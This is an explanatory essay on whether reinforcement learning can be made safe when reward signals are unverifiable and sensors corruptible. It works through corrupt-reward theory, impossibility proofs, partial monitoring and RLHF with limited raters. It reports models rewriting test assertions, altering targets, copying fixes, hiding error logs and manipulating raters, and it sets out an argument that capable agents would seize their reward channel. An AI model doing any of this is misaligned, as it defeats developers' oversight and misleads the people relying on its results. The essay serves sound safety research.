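# Can a Reward Signal Be Made Safe When It Cannot Be Verified and Every Sensor Can Be Compromised?

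## What makes a reward signal unverifiable, and how can a sensor be compromised?

In reinforcement learning, a system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the system to take high-reward actions more often. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Developers train game-playing programs and robots this way, and the method is now central to training large language models to solve mathematical and programming problems.

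In chess, the rules determine who has won, so the reward is easy to supply. Most other tasks have no such rule, so the developer has to produce the reward another way, such as with a camera and an image classifier, a suite of software tests, a person who rates answers, or another AI model that acts as a judge. Each of these is a sensor channel, meaning any route by which information about an outcome reaches the reward.

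*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents a thought experiment in which an AI runs the security system of a vault that holds a diamond. The building has many sensors and actuators that its owners do not know how to operate, and they can only watch the room through a camera. The AI searches over sequences of actions and carries out one it predicts will lead to a picture that people rate as good. Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owners judge the result by the picture alone. In the simplest version, the AI receives a reward of 1 when the camera shows the diamond in place and 0 when it does not.

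Two quantities are now in play. The true reward is how good the outcome is by the owners' intention, whether or not anyone can measure it: 1 if the diamond is there. The observed reward is the number that training receives, computed from the readings. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, connect the two by a corruption function C, which may differ from state to state:

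observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

While the camera works, C leaves the number unchanged. When a photograph of the diamond is taped over the lens, C turns both 0 and 1 into 1, so the reading carries no information about the diamond. Training pushes up the left-hand side of the equation, but the owners care about the quantity inside the brackets. A reward signal is unverifiable when nobody has independent access to that quantity, so nobody can check whether an observed 1 came from a working camera or from the photograph.

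### Where a reading can go wrong

If the diamond is gone but the observed reward is still 1, the fault may lie in the scene. A glass copy sits on the pedestal, and the camera accurately transmits a picture of it. Similarly, code can pass its tests without doing its job. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers, with tests that check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. The tests run as written, and a program that doubles its first input passes both, but it returns 2 when asked for 1 + 2.

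The fault may instead lie in the sensor, as with the photograph over the lens. In programming tasks, the equivalent is an altered test. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports models that, when given write access to their own evaluation in an experiment, replace the test's assertions (the lines that stop the run when a result is wrong) with print statements that always pass. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains an older toy case in which an agent is supposed to keep tomatoes watered. One square changes what the agent sees, so standing there yields the maximum observed reward whatever the state of the plants.

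The line between changing the scene and tampering with the sensor is somewhat blurry. A camera with a photograph in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) resolve this by considering how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task (here, the diamond) rather than to the whole state of the world. By that standard, the photograph counts as interference because it breaks the link between the camera's image and the diamond.

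Finally, the signal can be corrupted between the sensor and the reward even when the scene and camera are both in order. A cable can be spliced, the scoring program edited, or the number overwritten. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes the code that computes the reward and the machine register that holds it in its list of exposed parts. Some versions of Super Mario, for example, have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves, and Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that a hypothetical capable agent could use it to set the score directly.

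One experiment shows that models may differ in which of these routes they take. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. One file states the problem and another holds the test, and the model can edit both. A trained model with 7 billion parameters overrode the test so that it always returned "true". A smaller one left the test alone and changed the target to a value it could reach. In the vault, this would be like swapping the reference picture that the scoring program compares with the camera image. The camera's reading would be accurate but the standard would be false, so the error would enter after the sensor.

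Roger and colleagues also wrote the vault as a Python program, in which all these routes can occur together. The vault is a list that contains a Diamond object. Three measurements follow each run: the greatest shine of any object in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In one sample, a robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and someone has overwritten the methods that report shine and description. Other samples replace Python's print function, which is outside the vault. The researchers wrote these actions by hand, so the dataset shows what tampering can look like but is not evidence that a trained system would invent it.

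Which repairs can help depends on where the fault is. Restoring the original test file before scoring undoes the edit to the test but does nothing about the function that doubles its input.

### Noise, systematic error and tampering

A reading can be wrong without anyone's doing. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random noise when, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or on the system's answer. A camera that misreports one frame in ten, whatever it is pointed at, has this fault. Let p be the share of bad outcomes that the channel accepts and q the share of good outcomes that it rejects. Then

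average observed reward = p + (1 − p − q) × true reward

With p and q both at 0.2, bad outcomes score 0.2 on average and good ones 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Common training methods compare answers with one another, which cancels the constant p, so learning is slower but still favors good outcomes. The gap disappears when p + q reaches 1, and beyond that point training rewards bad outcomes more than good ones.

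Experiments partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a run in which experimenters flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30 per cent noise, where the formula predicts only slower progress. Training can therefore withstand random noise in many cases, but how much it can withstand depends on the model.

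Systematic error depends on what the system produces. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of programs that mark mathematics answers, found that a trailing full stop or line break accounted for most wrongful rejections. Nobody had interfered with those programs. Such rejections do limited damage because, as Egashira and colleagues observed, a model can drop the rejected format and go on learning.

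Wrongful acceptance is worse. The same researchers trained models on sums with decimals and rigged the checker to accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a run with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a success rate of 0.6 per cent in that case, against 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even if the checker rarely erred at first, because the policy moved towards the cases the checker got wrong.

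Noise and systematic error are properties of a channel, whereas tampering, in the broad sense, is any action by the system that makes a reading better without making the outcome better. Tampering may exploit an existing fault or create a new one. If the vault's image classifier labels every bright object as a diamond, that systematic error exists whether or not the AI acts. The AI could exploit it by setting out pieces of glass, or create a new fault by turning the camera towards a poster.

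Many authors use "tampering" more narrowly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses "measurement tampering" for interfering with sensors or data collection, and "reward tampering" for changing how the reward is calculated. Others reserve "gaming" for exploiting a flawed reward and "tampering" for changing the process that computes it. That distinction is harder to apply when the reward comes from human raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies models that manipulate users into giving good ratings, and calls this "feedback gaming" because the models exploit the users' judgement without lastingly changing it. In the glossary by Roger and colleagues, the choice of term depends on how the developers worded the goal. A faked picture of a diamond is gaming if they wrote "reward the appearance of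 a diamond", but tampering if they wrote "reward a diamond". The owner has lost the diamond in both cases, which is a reason to prefer the broad sense of "tampering".

None of these faults is visible in the score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, notes that developers use the same program to select training data, rank policies, supply the reward and permit or block actions at run time. A single error in that program affects all four uses, and in each it looks like a correct result.

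### Channels within reach

A channel is reachable if the system could compromise it, and compromised if its reading no longer depends on the outcome in the intended way. Neither property implies the other. For example, a burglar can blind a camera that the AI cannot tamper with. In one example from the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields full reward. The paper's formal model separates the two properties by dividing states into safe ones, where the designers have ensured that readings are correct, and risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt.

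*Countdown-Code* gave eight models write access to the test during reinforcement learning, and only two learned to exploit it. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other six to imitate worked examples, about 1.2 per cent of which cheated. After another round of reinforcement learning, two of those six cheated in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at their peak, although their write access had not changed. An inspection that finds every channel sound is therefore evidence about the current policy, which further training can change.

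Developers can sometimes put a channel out of a model's reach. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a training set-up for coding agents that isolates the test files and restores them before scoring. Protecting the tests did not stop models from copying the finished fix from the software's version history. The copied code may well have worked, but the developers wanted a model that solves the problem itself, so they removed the history too.

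### Hard to judge, or corrupted

"Unverifiable" also commonly describes tasks on which competent judges legitimately disagree, such as assessing the merit of a poem. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way and proves that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate on such tasks. This problem can arise even when every instrument works perfectly. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal, by contrast, is a plain fact that any visitor to the room could check, but the owners can see the room only through the camera. More attentive judges or a better definition of quality might help with the poem, but they would help much less with the diamond if everyone watches the same falsified picture.

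Some tasks fall between these because they have a definite right answer that nobody can check in full. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines checks that test only necessary conditions, such as a few public unit tests or a required format. An answer that fails such a check is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. Here too the measurement is incomplete rather than corrupted, but a policy can exploit the gap by producing wrong answers that pass.

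In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a program compares an answer with a key or runs a set of tests. The name can mislead, because the program's result may still be unverifiable if nobody can establish that a pass means a correct solution.

This also limits the experimental evidence, because researchers need to know the truth to count how often a reading is false. Khalifa and colleagues chose arithmetic because its true reward is exact and easy to compute, and they withheld that reward from the model during training. Egashira and colleagues also used only tasks whose true reward they could check in practice. Applying either group's figures to settings where nobody can check the true reward is an inference.

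### Three meanings of "safe"

Calling training on such a signal safe can mean that the true reward is learnable, so a learner could eventually work out how good each outcome really is from the readings and what the designers know about possible faults. This leaves open what the system does with that knowledge. An AI may know that the diamond is gone and still keep the photograph over the lens, because its reward depends on what the camera shows.

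It can also mean that the system gains nothing by tampering. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. If tampering never meets both conditions, the system has no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes. The diamond may still be lost, because an AI with no motive to touch the camera can be fooled by a burglar's glass copy or may guard the vault badly.

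Or it can mean that harm stays bounded even if the system tampers. The usual measure is regret, the true reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual environment:

regret = expected total true reward of the best policy − expected total true reward of the policy in use

If the best policy keeps the diamond in place on 99 nights out of 100 and the actual policy manages 90, the regret is 9. A guarantee has to hold for the worst environment that the designers consider possible, since they do not know which one they are in. Its bound on regret also has to be well below 100 over 100 nights, because with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can lose more than that. A system can have low regret and still fail on both other counts. It could fake its readings on one night in a hundred and never discover the true reward, provided that it guards the diamond properly on the other ninety-nine.

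## Can a learner recover the true reward if any reading may be false?

A learner cannot recover the true reward unless something other than the readings limits how wrong they can be. Everitt and colleagues proved this in their 2017 paper by adding the corruption function to the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. Other researchers have found much the same problem in different settings, including one where human raters answer honestly but see only part of what happened.

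### The corrupt reward model

The standard description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function C, so a system in state s receives C_s(R(s)) instead of the true reward R(s). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many states, actions and reward values.

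The learner is given only a class of processes that contains the one it is in. For example, the class might contain every combination of a reward function from one list and a corruption function from another. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history so far (states visited, actions taken, readings received) and picks the next action, possibly at random. Any learning algorithm is therefore a policy, however much computing power it uses. The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret over all processes in the class.

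### Every world has a twin

Suppose the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for any policy, starting state and number of steps,

worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

Everitt and colleagues call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after earlier results by Wolpert and Macready on optimisation. The proof takes any world in the class, with reward function R and corruption function C, and builds a twin. In the twin, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function subtracts its input from 1 before applying C. The two subtractions cancel, so the reading in state s is

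C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s))

which is also the reading in the original world. Since the class contains all functions, it contains the twin. The policy receives the same readings in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way in both.

Let G be the policy's expected total true reward over t steps in the original world. In the twin the total is t − G, because every step that earned r now earns 1 − r. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The best possible total in the twin is then t − m, and the policy that did worst in the original world is the one that earns it. So

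regret in the original world = M − G

regret in the twin = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m for any policy, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose a robot spends each of 100 nights in one of two rooms and earns a true reward of 1 for each night in the room that holds the diamond. The camera in the left room reads 0 and the camera in the right room reads 1. If both cameras work, the diamond is on the right. In the twin world, the diamond is on the left and both cameras invert their readings.

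| Policy | Regret if both cameras work | Regret if both are inverted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right room | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always the left room | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 nights in each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Splitting the time equally meets the bound exactly, since the largest possible regret is 100. It also makes no use of the cameras.

With more rooms, no policy can do as well as the bound allows. If ten rooms all read 0 and one holds the diamond, the readings are the same wherever the diamond is, so the policy must spend an average of ten or fewer of its 100 nights in at least one room. If the diamond is in that room, the regret is at least 90. Half is therefore the learner's most favourable case, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform one that acts at random. Their household robot, which gets full reward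 in the shower, cannot solve the problem by baking cakes instead, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the class contains every function. The 2017 paper calls the result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, nothing connects the reading to the true reward. The theorem concerns guarantees and does not give a probability that the inverted world is the real one.

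Excluding the twin can let the robot avoid regret even if it never learns the true reward. Suppose the owners of the two rooms know that at least one camera works. This rules out the inverted world, which requires both cameras to be faulty. Three possibilities remain: a diamond only in the right room, one in each room, or none in either. The robot still cannot tell which is true, but always choosing the right room now has zero regret, because the left room is never better.

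The theorem assumes nothing about intent, so a burglar, a loose cable or the system itself could cause the false readings. It also makes the learner's task easier by assuming that the system always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and corruption that the system's own actions can alter as open questions. Allowing either would enlarge the class of environments, which cannot lower the worst-case regret of any policy.

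Finally, the bound is a share of M − m, which depends on how much the system's actions matter. If a timetable fixes the robot's room on all but two nights in 100, M − m is at most 2 and the bound falls to 1. Narrowing what a system can affect therefore limits the damage even when nobody can learn the true reward.

### Treating the reading as evidence

A system could treat the reading as evidence about the true reward rather than as the goal, much as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence about a patient's health. It would then have no reason to stand in a shower if it believed the reading there was false. Everitt and colleagues model this as a Bayesian agent that starts with a probability for each world in the class, updates these probabilities as readings arrive, and acts to maximise expected true reward.

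They also make the problem much easier by assuming that some states are safe and that at most q of the risky ones are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there. High rewards are common: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of one half or more, and similar conditions hold at every other threshold. Even so, Theorem 16 of the paper shows that for any q of at least two there is a class meeting all these conditions in which the Bayesian agent's worst-case regret per step tends to

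1 − 1/(number of risky states)

An agent that simply maximises the observed reward has the same limit.

The construction needs only two false readings. Suppose five risky rooms read 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the agent visits them all and judges the room that reads 1.0 to be the best. All five readings are correct in one world, while in another the room that reads 1.0 is worth 0.2 and the room that reads 0.2 is worth 1.0. The agent sees the same numbers in both worlds and settles in the same room, so in the second world it earns 0.2 per step when it could have earned 1.0. The regret of 0.8 per step equals 1 − 1/5, and with 100 rooms it would be 0.99. An agent that preferred the room reading 0.8 would do no better in the worst case, because the class also contains a world in which that room is worth 0.2.

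The states guaranteed to be safe do not help here, because a correct reading in one state carries no information about any other. (The discussion of trusted checks covers the case where it does.) The proof also relies on the agent settling on a single favourite state, which makes its choice predictable. Almost all starting probabilities lead to a single favourite, but an agent that picks at random among many high-reading states is harder to fool. Quantilisation is based on this idea.

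Theorem 16 is again about the worst case. If the agent gives the swapped world a probability of one in a million, and that figure is right, its expected loss is tiny. But this protection depends on the starting probabilities being accurate, which the agent cannot confirm from the readings.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the corrupt states in their examples are the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption fell at random. However, any system that seeks high readings will be drawn to falsely high ones. In one of their simulations, a grid of 25 tiles had four good tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that read 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, ended with an average observed reward of 0.924 and an average true reward of about 0.009. This agent maximised the observed reward, so the result illustrates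 the attraction but does not test the Bayesian agent.

A system that learns by watching people instead of reading a reward signal can run into the same difficulty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two states in which the system, whenever it is in the second, perceives the person as trying to stay there. The person may prefer that state, or may be trying to leave it while the system's perception is faulty there. Both explanations predict the same movements between the states, so more observation does not help. A system that considers faulty perception less likely than working perception stays in the second state, and has the maximum regret if its perception was faulty. This example is more contrived than the shower example, and the researchers acknowledge that such systems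 may be less vulnerable.

### "Hopeless" games

Partial monitoring, an older branch of learning theory, studies learners who may never see how well they are doing. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment produces an outcome. The action and outcome together determine the learner's loss and the signal it sees, but the learner may not see the loss itself.

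The smallest worst-case regret a learner can achieve over T rounds grows in one of four ways. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved this for games with two outcomes, except some degenerate cases, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite games.

| Class | Growth of regret | Size after 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms |
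|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

In the first three classes, the average loss per round, relative to the best fixed action, shrinks towards zero, but in a hopeless game it does not. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the example of two actions that produce the same feedback, so the learner cannot find out which is better. A robot is playing such a game if it must choose which of two rooms to guard and its screen is blank whichever it chooses. If it can also open both doors and look, but must give up a night's guarding to do so, the game becomes hard instead of hopeless. The robot can look often at first and then less and less, so its average loss still shrinks towards zero.

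The corrupt reward problem fits this framework if the hidden "outcome" is defined as the pair of the true reward function and the corruption function, at least when the system can go to any state at each step. The twin worlds then produce the same signal for every action, and the game is hopeless.

The two results differ in strength. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that the classification concerns only how regret depends on the number of rounds, so a game is hopeless even if the learner loses just a thousandth of a point per round forever. The No Free Lunch theorem puts the loss at half the maximum or more. The practical advantage of partial monitoring is that designers can work out a game's class before training if they can write down which signal follows each action and outcome. A gentler definition of regret for hopeless games compares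 the learner with an objective it could achieve. This assesses the learner more fairly but doesn't help the owner of the diamond.

### Honest raters who see only part of the outcome

Unlike the false readings discussed so far, the feedback in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) comes from human raters who report their opinions honestly but see only part of what the system did. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outcomes and a model trained on those comparisons supplies the reward. It assumes that a rater forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, and is more likely to choose the outcome with the higher expected value under that belief.

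Training on such comparisons produces a policy that looks as good as possible to the rater. The researchers prove that this policy must have at least one of two faults if it is not truly optimal and each outcome always produces the same observation. The first, deceptive inflation, is making the rater overestimate its results more than a truly optimal policy would. The second, overjustification, is giving up true reward, compared with a truly optimal policy, to avoid being underestimated. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If users rarely suspect this when they see a clean log, the assistant learns to hide the errors.

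The designers might correct for this if they knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each observation. Lang and colleagues grant them that knowledge and unlimited comparisons as well, and ask what remains unknown. In the vault, suppose the owners think that a picture of the diamond means a real diamond with probability 0.9 and a photograph over the lens with probability 0.1. Their ratings then reveal only the average

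0.9 × value of the diamond + 0.1 × value of the photograph

Suppose an empty pedestal counts as 0 and this average is 0.9 according to the ratings. The intended values, 1 for the diamond and 0 for the photograph, fit this average. Values of about 0.89 for the diamond and 1 for the photograph also fit, and a system that maximised those values would tape up the photograph.

The general result has the same form. G is the list of true values for every possible sequence of states, and B is the table of beliefs that turns those values into the rater's expectations. The comparisons determine B·G up to a constant. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the set of changes to G that B turns into zero and that leave values some reward function on states could produce. These changes do not affect the comparisons. No algorithm can choose among the reward functions that remain possible without further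 assumptions, and some of those functions lead to policies even worse than those from ordinary training on the ratings.

This is still a milder obstacle than the No Free Lunch theorem, because the ambiguity is sometimes zero. In another of their examples, a package that installs successfully leaves no message, but the ratings and the rater's known beliefs together determine the values completely. When the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In four simulated cases, a learner that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

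*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the belief model less demanding. It describes a belief as a list of features that the person takes to be present, such as "the hand has grasped the ball", because people do not hold a probability for every sequence of events. In an early experiment by other researchers, raters watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand that was merely in front of the ball. A learner that knew the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could credit their approval to grasping instead. The ambiguity disappears if the beliefs raters form across all observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. The belief model need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the true one. Lang and Forré propose adapting large pretrained models to build it, but have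 not tested this.

Both papers help a learner find out what people value, but they assume it already knows what really happened. If the vault's owners rate pictures they are sure about, a learner can find out that they want the diamond. To score a particular night, it must also know whether the diamond was there, which the ratings do not show. The owners could ask the system, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, training favours the answer the evaluator will accept over the true one whenever a capable system can predict the evaluator's mistakes.

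### Would a preference for simple explanations settle it?

A world in which every camera reports the exact opposite of the truth seems contrived, so we might expect a learner that prefers simple explanations to dismiss it. The standard way to make this preference precise is to measure a hypothesis by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and to halve its starting probability for each extra bit of length.

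In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine this idea for a closely related problem, inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner that can predict the behaviour perfectly still has to separate R from p.

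Someone who eats chocolate every evening may want chocolate and act sensibly, or may want to avoid it and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. In general, if a planner p with reward R explains the behaviour, so does the planner −p with reward −R, where −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs add only a few bits to the description in any ordinary programming language, so length barely helps us choose between the two.

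Other explanations are about as short as any can be, because they can be built from the behaviour alone with very little extra code. One is that the person wants exactly whatever they do and always succeeds, and another is that they want nothing and act from fixed habit. An explanation that a human would accept has to contain more, because it must specify the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of that effect, which was apparently greater for chocolate than for wine.

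The same argument applies to sensors. Armstrong and Mindermann treat ignorance of the reward function as equivalent to an arbitrarily corrupted reward channel, and they take the bound of one half from Everitt and colleagues. The twin world differs from the original by two subtractions, so its description is again a few bits longer. A short explanation of the vault's readings is that the camera works and the true reward is whatever it shows. This corresponds to assuming that people want whatever they do. The explanation stops being correct as soon as someone tapes a photograph over the lens.

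How much this proves depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right answer has a one-symbol name, which would make it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation have short descriptions. Even hypotheses of "comparable complexity" can differ greatly in prior probability, since a difference of ten bits makes the longer one about a thousand times less probable. However, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no amount of data changes this ratio, which reflects the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, and they give informal reasons for this.

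People can judge what others want, often with some agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which the paper calls normative assumptions, and that a machine would need some of these too. For sensors, a mild assumption of this kind is that readings are right more often than wrong. This would rule out the fully inverted world but not the five-room case of Theorem 16, since three of those readings are correct.

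### Limits on corruption that make learning possible

Results that do recover the true reward start from a stronger assumption about the errors. The simplest is that the designers know the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues from 2020, which shows how an estimate of the corruption process can be used to build an unbiased estimate of the true reward. The correction reverses the earlier formula for random noise, with p again the rate of wrongful acceptance and q the rate of wrongful rejection:

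estimated true reward = (observed reward − p) / (1 − p − q)

If both error rates are 0.2, an average reading of 0.8 corresponds to a true reward of 1. If both are 0.8, the same reading corresponds to a true reward of 0. A learner cannot tell from the readings alone which pair of rates is right, so it has to estimate them from cases where somebody knows the true reward.

A learner may not need the exact error rates if it knows that errors are random and fairly rare. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the experimenters flip all the test results for a group of answers with probability p. On average this multiplies the training signal by 1 − 2p, so its direction stays correct while p is below one half. At p = 1 the signal is exactly reversed, as in the twin world. The paper notes that this result comes from its flipping rule and does not apply to faulty checkers in general. *Noise-corrected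 GRPO* (2025) studies random errors whose rates may differ from question to question. It proves that training on the noisy reward still improves the true success rate if a penalty term, which grows as the new policy moves away from the old one, stays small enough.

Other work lets an adversary choose the errors but limits how many there can be. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an attacker corrupts on average a fraction ε of the readings for each combination of state and action. To prove a limit on what any learner can achieve, the paper uses two worlds with indistinguishable readings, much as Everitt and colleagues do, but here the worlds can differ only by an amount proportional to √ε. Cutting the corrupted share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent therefore halves the unavoidable uncertainty. If uncorrupted readings contain no noise, the learner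 can match the guarantees that ordinary Q-learning has without corruption. These results require most visits to a state to give an uncorrupted reading. A photograph taped over a lens violates this condition because it gives the same false reading on every visit.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) assumes the learner knows an upper limit on the total number of flipped labels. The adversary sees each correct human label before deciding whether to flip it, and the learner cannot ask about the same attempt twice. If the limit equalled the number of labels, two people with opposite preferences could produce identical data, and the twin argument would apply again.

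Another kind of assumption concerns where errors occur. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so that two states cannot differ in reward by more than the distance between them. False readings then stand out as spikes. In one of the paper's grids, a corner tile reads 11 while the tiles one step away read 6 and 7. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate this limit, removes the worst until no violations remain, and replaces each suspicious reading with the lowest value that its trusted neighbours allow.

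A standard learning method that used the uncorrected readings in this grid earned an average true reward of 48. With the correction, it earned 64, the same as a learner given the true rewards, though it needed about 1.8 times as many training episodes. It also reached 64 in a second grid where the best route passed through corrupt tiles, a case the paper's guarantee of optimality does not cover.

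The designers have to supply the measure of distance, and the method can catch only errors that are less smooth than the truth. In the twin world, the true reward is 1 − R, which changes gradually if R does. When the original readings are accurate, the twin world's readings are then just as smooth as its true rewards, so the algorithm would find no spikes and would accept every false reading. Mancuso and colleagues exclude that world by assuming that some readings are correct and that corrupt ones always stand out.

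## Would a trained system interfere with its own sensors?

A system that can reach its sensors may still leave them alone, as most of the models in *Countdown-Code* did during ordinary reinforcement learning. The impossibility results don't help predict which models will tamper, because they hold whether a burglar or the system itself falsifies the readings. A system might tamper because it plans ahead and predicts that tampering will increase its reward. It might also tamper because it did so by chance during training, scored well, and became more likely to do it again.

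### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes the planning version of the problem. In it, an idealised agent observes its surroundings only through a program called the "delusion box", which the agent can rewrite to choose what it sees.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers four kinds of agent, each with access to a box that can change what it observes. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the maximum reward. One that seeks a goal would make it appear that it had reached the goal, and one that tries to predict its observations would make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would leave the box alone, since it would learn nothing about the world from invented observations.

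Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out a partial restraint on tampering. If an agent navigates with the same camera that determines its reward, putting a photograph over the lens also blinds the agent, which may need to see to keep the reward coming. This restraint disappears when the reward has its own sensor. A coding model, for example, can read the code without the test suite.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

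In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask what a very capable system would conclude about where its reward comes from. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the image, and the system receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers don't have to work out what to reward, and any remaining fault is in the channel between the box and the system.

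Up to now, the camera has always seen what the box displayed. The system's past rewards therefore fit two models equally well:

distal model: reward = the number on the box

proximal model: reward = the number the camera sees

There are other proximal models, such as one in which the reward is whatever number travels down a certain wire. The designers hope the system will adopt the distal model, because maximising the number on the box means improving the world.

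The system can find out which model is right. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes the obvious test of putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The reward comes from the image, so the system receives 0.9 and has to drop the distal model. No observation could have refuted the idea that reward depends on the number that arrives, because the system can, by definition, observe only rewards that have arrived.

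Unlike the learner in the No Free Lunch theorem, which could not tell two worlds apart, this system can distinguish between its two hypotheses. But it keeps the one the designers did not want, so better learning makes the result worse.

### Six premises

The claim that a system would run this test and then act on the result depends on six assumptions. Cohen explains them in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* and defends them at greater length in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022).

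The first is that a sufficiently advanced system forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is a system that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points.

The second premise is that the system weighs the cost of finding something out against the benefit. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, while showing the camera a 1 would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is true. A system that gives this model probability p, and has T steps left, can expect to gain from a test about

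p × 0.4 × T − cost of the test

If p is 0.1 and a million steps remain, the first part is 40,000, so even a test with large drawbacks is worth running. If p is one in a billion and five steps remain, the first part is two billionths, and no test is worth running.

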